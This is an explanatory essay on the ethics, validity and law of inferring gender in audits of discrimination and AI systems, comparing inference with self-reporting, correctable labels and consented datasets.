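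A measurement is valid if it supports the claim someone makes with it. A valid measurement can still have an illegitimate use. For example, an oppressive state might accurately identify members of a minority to mistreat them. Dong and Wang give four examples from employment.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Self-reported gender identity, to measure a wage gap | Self-reported gender identity, to measure discrimination by recruiters who look people up online |
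| Illegitimate | Perceived gender inferred from online photographs, to measure discrimination by those recruiters | Perceived gender inferred from online photographs, to measure a wage gap |

Even the best data on gender identity can therefore be the wrong data to use. If a recruiter mistakes a non-binary applicant for a woman and rejects the application for that reason, the applicant's own answer, "non-binary", does not record the gender the recruiter perceived.

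Inferring gender always needs a justification, and the benefits of an audit can sometimes provide one, so "illegitimate" here does not mean "never allowed." Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that any restriction of a right needs a justification, but only an unjustified restriction violates the right.

### Two kinds of sexism

Whether auditors may infer gender depends on what they are trying to detect. Traditional sexism, directed at women and femininity, is often based on how the perpetrator perceives the victim's gender. A man who harasses people in the street does not ask about their gender identity, and he may harass a non-binary person he takes for a woman. A tool that records perceived gender can measure such treatment because the perception is part of the cause.

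Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms. Labels of "woman" or "man" don't show whether someone is trans, non-binary or visibly nonconforming, so an audit that uses them cannot compare these people with others. Using an automated classifier is also partly a form of this sexism, since it misgenders many of the same people. Dong and Wang therefore call for other methods of studying oppositional sexism, and criticise researchers who mention the harm in a footnote and use the classifiers anyway.

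Traditional and oppositional sexism can't be cleanly separated by whether they depend on appearance. Some oppositional sexism does, as when guards stop women with short hair. Traditional sexism can also depend on information that a face or name doesn't reveal. For example, an employer that knows from staff records which employees are women may refuse to promote them because it expects them to take parental leave. It is more useful for an auditor to ask what the person who discriminated knew. If that was a name or a picture, perceived gender is the right thing to measure, and otherwise it is only a proxy.

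Inferred gender can still be good enough for measuring a wage gap, although the table lists this use as invalid. If a tool is highly precise and its errors are unrelated to pay, the measured gap will be only slightly smaller than the true one, which would rarely change anyone's conclusion. Validity is a matter of degree, and Dong and Wang themselves recommend testing for it by comparing results from inferred labels with results from self-reported ones.

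### Conditions for use

Dong and Wang would allow an auditor to infer gender only if the audit brings a benefit that other reasonable methods cannot. Even a perfectly accurate audit does not justify the harm of inferring gender if it measures something trivial or nobody acts on it. They also consider the harm of doing nothing. In the US, companies and politicians attacked a regulator's estimates of borrowers' race as statistically invalid in order to limit its power to fight discrimination. Dong and Wang worry that a blanket claim that inferred gender is always invalid would help such opponents of anti-discrimination regulation.

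Auditors should first look for records in which people have stated their own gender. In a study of films, identifying the actors and reading their biographies would probably be more accurate than classifying each face. Identifying them would require manual work or facial recognition, which raises its own ethical problems.

If no such source exists, the auditor should define perceived gender narrowly, for example as "the gender recruiters perceive from a written name", and collect judgements from recruiters to train and test the tool. The tool should use the information those observers had. For pictures, this includes clothes and hairstyle, which people can choose, as well as the shape of the face. The auditor should then report only totals and averages.

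Dong and Wang also advise keeping predicted probabilities instead of hard labels. Doing so made the measured gap less accurate in the test on North Carolina voters, so the auditor should check the method against some self-reported data before relying on it.

### Perceived by whom?

Dong and Wang say in a footnote that how the possibly discriminatory decision-maker perceives a person's gender often matters most, though they add that discrimination at scale is more complex. The problem deserves more discussion, because most tools learn from whoever was available to label the data.

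Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs. Recruiters perceive 500 as women and 500 as men, and invite 30% of the perceived women and 40% of the perceived men to an interview. An auditor's tool matches the judgements of online crowd workers perfectly, but the crowd workers disagree with the recruiters on the gender of 50 people in each group.

| | Seen as women by recruiters | Seen as men by recruiters | Invited | Rate |
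|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "woman" | 450 | 50 | 155 | 31% |
| Labelled "man" | 50 | 450 | 195 | 39% |

The auditor would report a gap of 8 points instead of 10, although a test against the crowd's labels would show no errors. The disagreement could be larger when the observers come from another culture. A recruiter in Beijing who reads a name in Chinese characters often knows whether it is masculine or feminine, but a recruiter in Boston who sees only "Wei" may not.

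Recruiters may also disagree about an applicant's gender. If six in ten would perceive an applicant as a woman, the label "woman" is wrong about how the other four would perceive that applicant, and only one of the ten may have read the application. An auditor could record the share of recruiters who perceive the applicant as a woman, but this would not show how the recruiter who made the decision perceived the applicant.

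An audit of a whole society has no single observer. A woman's pay, for example, reflects decades of judgements by teachers, employers and relatives, some of whom knew her well. Asking her gender is therefore simpler than inferring it, and closer to what the audit needs.

### Whether reporting only totals limits the harm

Dong and Wang argue that totals are less illegitimate because any single label has less authority in them. Nobody loses a job or gets stopped at a door because 42% of applicants are reported to be women. An error in a total also matters less to the people concerned than a wrong label shown on a screen.

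Software normally labels each person's gender before calculating totals. If the auditor keeps those labels, someone else can use them to target individuals. The published list of language-technology authors shows how long such labels can remain in circulation. Publishing only totals therefore doesn't protect people unless the auditor also deletes the labels or restricts access to them. A tool that returned only totals, as Lockhart and colleagues suggest, would be even safer, although its maker would still see the names.

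Reporting only totals does not prevent erasure, because a report that divides everyone into women and men implies that non-binary people do not exist, even if it shows no individual labels. Reporting only totals would also not satisfy Keyes, who objects to assigning a gender without consent, not only to publishing the result.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a compromise that lets people correct their labels. An app analyses a picture of the user's face and displays a label. The user can enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and the correction is final. If the user enters nothing within five seconds, the app treats the label as confirmed.

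Quaresmini and Zanotti's app would at first fail to identify any non-binary people, because they train its classifier on faces labelled only male or female. They hope it would improve as people corrected it and agreed to let it learn from their pictures. They have built a prototype but report no tests with users. They would also forbid using the app's label to grant or refuse a service, because of cases like that of Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman who was accepted by a women-only app's software and later excluded by a human reviewer.

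Treating silence as agreement creates a problem for anyone who audits the app's records. Suppose the classifier never suggests "non-binary", and half of the non-binary users enter a correction in time. The records would show half the true number, and nobody could tell a woman who accepted her label from a non-binary person who didn't correct theirs in time. Quaresmini and Zanotti admit that the burden of correcting labels may fall unfairly on people who already face discrimination. They largely accept the objection that the app could simply ask, but say that fairness should come before speed.

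The method does not work for scraped pictures, because the people in them never see the label. An auditor could publish a website where people could search for themselves, but few would know about it, and anyone correcting a label would have to reveal who they are.

### When asking is said to be impossible

Many researchers accept that asking is better but say they cannot do it. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, prefer self-identification on scientific and ethical grounds, but call automated inference "unavoidable" for large studies of historical publications. A year later, the same two researchers and two colleagues concluded that studies of publications can include all genders only if they stop inferring gender from names or photographs. Both statements can be true, because nobody can survey authors who died in 1950, and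 an audit of their names cannot count the non-binary people among them.

The argument is weaker for living people with published email addresses. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026), a dataset built from publication records, says that self-identification best captures identity but is "not feasible" at its scale. It infers gender from names and presents the results as indicators for whole communities. Asking every researcher may be impractical, but Lockhart and colleagues surveyed almost 20,000 authors by email. This suggests that makers of a large dataset could at least survey a sample, publish error rates for their own population and report how many people fall outside the two labels.

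### What an auditor gains and loses by asking

The wording of the question matters. Lockhart and colleagues asked about being transgender separately. If they had offered a single list of "man", "woman" and "transgender", a trans man would have had to choose between two correct answers. *Using gender in surveys* describes a recommendation to let people answer in their own words, but it uses three response categories because survey adjustment usually needs a fixed set. This adjustment gives more weight to answers from groups that responded too rarely, so it requires knowing each group's share of the population, which is often missing for non-binary people.

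Combining answers into one category can hide differences between the people in it. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* gives the example of Hmong people in the US, whose severe disadvantage is hidden when statistics combine them with other Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Auditors can store people's own words and combine them into categories later, but they cannot recover details they never collected.

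Non-response can bias a simple count more than a name-based classifier does. Suppose women make up 40% of a field, and 16% of the women but only 12% of the men answer a survey. The auditor would report 47% women, which is seven points too high. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, Genderize.io's estimate of the share of women among respondents was less than two points off.

Inferred labels can help detect this problem. The auditor has a name for everyone on the mailing list, so they can compare the share of people the tool labels as women among those who answered and those who did not. A large difference would suggest that women and men responded at different rates. The auditor needs only totals for this check, and uses inference to support the survey instead of replacing it.

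The tool has no label for non-binary people, so the same comparison is impossible for them. They made up about 0.8% of the respondents in the survey's chart of error rates. If they were twice as likely to answer as other people, their true share was about 0.4%, and if they were half as likely, about 1.6%.

In Lockhart and colleagues' study, 628 people answered the survey but skipped the question about gender. They seem to have differed from the other respondents, because a tool that infers race from names misclassified 51% of them, compared with 14% of respondents overall. An auditor who dropped them would therefore not be dropping a random group.

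### Risks to the people who answer

A record that someone is trans or non-binary can harm that person if an employer, a relative or a hostile government obtains it. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* notes that states have used demographic attributes as criteria for violence, including detention and deportation. It also cites a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable with sensitive attributes determining what they saw. People may fear that their audit answers will be used for something else.

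The US digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) says that handling demographic data responsibly matters as much as how it is measured, and recommends combining methods to strengthen protection. An auditor could, for example, have an outside body collect people's answers, keep them separate from names, and pass on only averages.

Lockhart and colleagues protected respondents by withholding their raw survey data and any results for groups of fewer than ten people, but this left the smallest groups out of the report. Their survey was not anonymous, which they think kept the number of abusive replies low. It may also have discouraged trans scholars who are not out to their colleagues from responding. An auditor who uses a survey has to choose which of these problems to risk.

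Inference does not avoid the danger. A leaked file of predicted labels can also expose people, and they never had the chance to refuse.

### Datasets of people who stated their gender

Auditors who are testing a system, rather than counting the people in a collection, can use pictures of people who described themselves. Meta's Casual Conversations v2 (2023) contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries, who gave their own age and gender. Sony's FHIBE (2025) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Participants consented to this use and can withdraw their pictures. FHIBE records pronouns instead of gender. Pronouns are useful but don't always indicate gender, because some non-binary people use "she" or "he".

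With such data, an auditor doesn't have to guess anyone's gender to test whether a face detector, for instance, misses non-binary people more often than others. But the auditor cannot use the data to count the women in LAION-400M, and error rates measured on the data may not apply to blurred or crowded web pictures.

Sample size is the main limit. A collection of 2,000 people that is 1% non-binary contains 20 non-binary people. If a detector misses two of them, its measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the detector misses 5% of women and men, the auditor cannot tell whether it does better, worse or equally well on non-binary people. Even zero errors among the 20 would be weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

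Forty errors among 400 non-binary people would also give a measured rate of 10%, but the confidence interval would shrink to about 7% to 13%. An auditor needs nearly 200 non-binary participants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that a system misses 10% of non-binary people and 5% of others. Taking more pictures of the same 20 people helps much less, because a detector that fails on one picture of a person is likely to fail on the next.

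The makers of such a dataset can recruit more non-binary people than a random sample would contain. This makes the estimated error rate for the group more precise, although volunteers may differ from people who would never take part. Even a wide confidence interval is more informative than a two-label audit, which produces no estimate for non-binary people. The interval also shows how uncertain the estimate is, whereas a classifier's count of 200 million faces can look precise even when it is wrong.

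### What the law lets auditors collect

In the EU, an organisation can ask people their gender if it has a lawful reason and needs the answer for a stated purpose, such as an audit for discrimination. Asking whether someone is transgender may fall under the GDPR's stricter rules for "special" categories of data, such as race and health, because the answer can reveal medical history. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process data in these categories to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, including limits on access and a duty to delete the data afterwards.

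People also have a right to accurate records. In *Deldits* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a public authority must correct inaccurate data about a person's gender identity and may not demand proof of surgery. A predicted label stored with someone's name is also personal data, so that person could presumably demand a correction. An auditor who infers the gender of identifiable Europeans is therefore subject to the same rules as one who asks them.

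Outside lending, no general US federal law stops a private auditor from asking adults their gender, and the 2025 executive order does not apply to private surveys. Public bodies often have less freedom. Dong and Wang note that the US tax and patent offices are often not allowed to collect data on sex or race, and that privacy rules can prevent agencies from sharing the data they have.

Some states, including Oregon and Delaware, treat a person's status as transgender or non-binary as sensitive data. Companies covered by these states' privacy laws generally need consent to process it. An auditor who asks people their gender can obtain that consent along with the answer.
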